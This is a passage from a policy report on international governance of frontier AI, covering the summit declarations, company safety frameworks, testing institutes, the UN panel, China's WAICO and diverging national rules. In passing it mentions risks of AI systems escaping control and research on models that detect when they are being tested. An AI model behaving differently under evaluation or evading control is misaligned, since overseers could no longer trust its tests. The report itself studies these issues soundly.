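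In September a group of New York legislators went further. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for governments, and to let third parties verify it. Such an agreement between competitors could conflict with antitrust law.

Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, discusses how the two countries could turn general goals into claims that each can check, and how they could jointly develop methods that both trust. Joint development would help reduce the suspicion that one side has built a weakness into the equipment. But the two governments first have to decide what they want to check. Amodo says that engineers need guidance from governments and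 companies on which claims matter most, because some of the tools can verify only one claim.

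## What have states agreed on frontier AI so far?

Outside the European Union, no international agreement requires governments to have frontier AI models tested before release or to report accidents involving them. Since 2023, states have mostly agreed on voluntary declarations about AI in general, and the most widely signed declaration is the least demanding. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

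### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

| Summit | Main subject of the text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
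| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills and economic growth | 87 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley, governments declared that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially through cyber attacks and biotechnology. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure such dangers, but set no limits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that China did not sign the Seoul text six months later but did not rule out taking part in future.

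In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance wanted to talk about AI's opportunities and warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the declaration included too little on national security.

Both of them returned to endorse the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The text, which India's embassy in Belgrade has published in full, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Its paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the declaration when India released it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91,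 so a few probably joined later.

The United States and China have both endorsed two summit texts, neither of which required anything of them. Other governments also contributed to the move away from safety. Most of those at the New Delhi summit have no frontier developer to regulate, and their pressing concern is whether they will be able to use the technology at all.

Hosts also set the agenda. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that this and an improvised secretariat limit the summits' effect on policy. They want a permanent secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that wide participation does not crowd out work on frontier models. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026).

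### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

The most specific promises of the summit series came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and others later brought the total to twenty, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit, including thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds.

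It is easy to check whether a company has published its framework. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two of the eight, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had not published one in June 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires it to give regulators a framework, so they may have one that the public cannot read.

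The frameworks' contents are less impressive. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the gap is a matter of choice, although low scores are not surprising given that those industries have had decades to develop their methods.

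One weak area, defining how much risk they would tolerate, bears directly on what the companies promised in Seoul. All twelve scored below 25% on this because they tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a defined threshold, nobody can show that a company has crossed it.

The promise to stop has also weakened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, but its reading of Anthropic's policy matches the revision the company announced in February. It is hard to say whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments, because they let each company choose and revise its own thresholds and created no body to judge the result.

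The Seoul commitments may matter most for their influence on later rules. California and the EU now expect the largest developers to have the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The summit was only part of the reason for these frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before it.

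### The network of government institutes

Governments also agreed in Seoul to link the public institutes that study and test advanced AI. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. The institutes have run joint tests to compare their methods, but the network has no power to stop the release of an AI model.

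The institutes' names have changed with the politics. In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That December, the network also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". It is unclear how active the network has been as a body in 2026.

CAISI agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to similar agreements it made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But the executive order that President Trump signed in June gives the Treasury and two security agencies the lead on early access, and gives CAISI's parent body only a consultative role. If the security agencies end up doing the testing, the US may be able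 to share less with the other institutes.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, by consensus, a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year mandate. It reviews evidence but cannot inspect companies or demand data. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members. In its first report, in July, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

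The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That is sensible for a body that needs rival governments to accept its findings, but governments still have to decide how to respond to them.

States had their first chance to agree on frontier AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

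Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, as a co-chair of one session recalled in a UN transcript. The outcome, which fell far short of this, was a summary by the two diplomats who chaired the meeting rather than a text negotiated by states. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the two chairs saw agreement emerging, none of which is the testing of frontier models: AI's promise for development, unequal access to it, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

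The consultations before the meeting help explain this. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The United States took part at a low level. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Two countries have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a worldwide forum can do little about frontier models without them. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has so far authorised no later meeting.

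### The G7 and China's new organisation

The G7's main instrument on advanced AI is a voluntary questionnaire, part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Developers describe how they manage risks, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have submitted reports, but Meta, xAI and Mistral, also based in G7 countries, have not. Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026.

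The G7 leaders did not mention it at their summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their AI commitments mainly concerned children and included age-appropriate chatbots and action against AI-generated abuse images.

China is building a more permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its premier proposed WAICO in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). By 12 August it had 38 founders, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but none from the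 G7 or the EU.

Each member of WAICO has one vote. Members try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail, according to an analysis in Kommersant by Anna Sytnik, a Russian policy expert. No single state therefore has a veto, but China hosts the organisation and holds the founding treaty. Sytnik also notes that WAICO covers only civilian AI and has neither a standing body of independent scientists nor compulsory arbitration.

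China was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. WAICO held its first meeting in Beijing in November, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, as Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports. Some participants in a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. On safety, that looks right so far. But many founding members want computing power, training and affordable models, and if China supplies these, they will have little reason to mind the lack of clear safety commitments.

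The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. It aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, and does not set rules for frontier models.

### Do national rules converge?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from GCSP, a Geneva security institute, argues that governments are converging even without a treaty. According to the piece, they share fears of cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. They also increasingly agree on testing before release and reporting serious incidents.

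The list of dangers is fairly consistent across jurisdictions. The EU's code of practice names the same four. California's law, SB 53, covers weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, but not manipulation. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also saw the international reports' broad categories of risk in Chinese law. The June order in the United States, however, is mainly about cyber security.

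The duties differ much more.

| Rule | Legal force | Before release | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Binding law, with a voluntary code for complying | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce severe risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and summarise risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
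| New York, RAISE Act | Binding | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Give the government up to 30 days' access | None |
| China | Binding for many public services, guidance on severe risks | Official assessment of many public services | Rapid, by GCSP's account |

The American order does not directly mention testing, as Tanner and colleagues point out, although GCSP treats it as an example of testing before release. The only purpose the order gives for the 30 days is to work out whether it covers the model. China's assessment is compulsory, but it has focused more on banned content, particularly political content, than on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

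Some of the other evidence for convergence comes from developers rather than governments. The Chinese framework that requires tests for extreme risks belongs to Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and the Emirati one belongs to G42, a company that signed the Seoul commitments. Both show that the ideas have spread, but neither binds other developers in its country.

States also set different thresholds for training compute. GCSP sees a consensus forming around models trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, and cites South Korean rules and a Chinese framework that use figures near the bottom of that range. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk from 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the bottom of GCSP's range.

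The definitions of an incident matter even more than the deadlines. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The EU code gives the developer five days to report the theft. The article lists theft of weights as something a Californian developer must report, but the statute counts such a breach only if it causes death or injury. New York has the same gap because the two states coordinated their definitions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its own policy had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

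Governments have converged much more on which dangers they worry about than on what they require developers to do. A common list of dangers would still save time if the United States and China ever negotiated a shared test, but neither could use the list to check whether the other's developers were already running one.

### What researchers agree on

Researchers have agreed on more than governments have. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI.

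The document updates a first version from 2025. It adds a fourth area of research, how societies can withstand failures and misuse, because prevention has not been enough. It puts more emphasis on open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and on models that can detect when they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

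The most useful idea for diplomats is probably "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that rivals can share without losing much. Boeing and Airbus, similarly, compete for customers but share information about accidents. Candidates for frontier AI include thresholds for unacceptable risk, incident reporting and some methods of verification.

The contributors spoke for themselves rather than their employers, and the text says it is "not a policy document". It also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents by using existing methods. More agreement among scientists would have made little difference in those cases, because developers lacked a reason to act on it.

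### Do overlapping forums help or hurt?

A government that dislikes one of these forums can choose another, which critics call forum shopping. They expect states to favour the least demanding forum, and the record partly supports them. The United States sent a junior delegation to Geneva and voted against the UN panel's members, but endorsed the New Delhi text and put its effort into Pax Silica. China did not join the Seoul text and later founded its own organisation.

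States don't always pick the weakest text. The Paris declaration committed its signatories to very little on safety, and the United States still refused to sign it, apparently because it disliked the agenda. A single forum might not have produced more either. If states could have negotiated only at the UN, any agreement would still have needed the consent of the same reluctant powers.

The opposing view is that agreement grows piece by piece. GCSP argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime, and gives civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as examples. Aviation fits poorly, because governments wrote a general convention in 1919, only 16 years after the first powered flight. A better example is the framework that companies promised in Seoul, which California made a legal duty less than two years later. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and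 colleagues summarise took a similar view, and one suggested that the UN coordinate other bodies' work instead of writing new rules.

This kind of growth depends on whether one forum can adopt another's rules. If New York and California report incidents in the same format, a third government can easily adopt it. Nobody can tell whether serious incidents are becoming more common if every jurisdiction counts them differently.

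It also depends on states being free to belong to more than one group. Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO in July, will soon find out whether they are. WAICO's agreement allows dual membership, but according to Kommersant, Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, is still considering its invitation to join WAICO.
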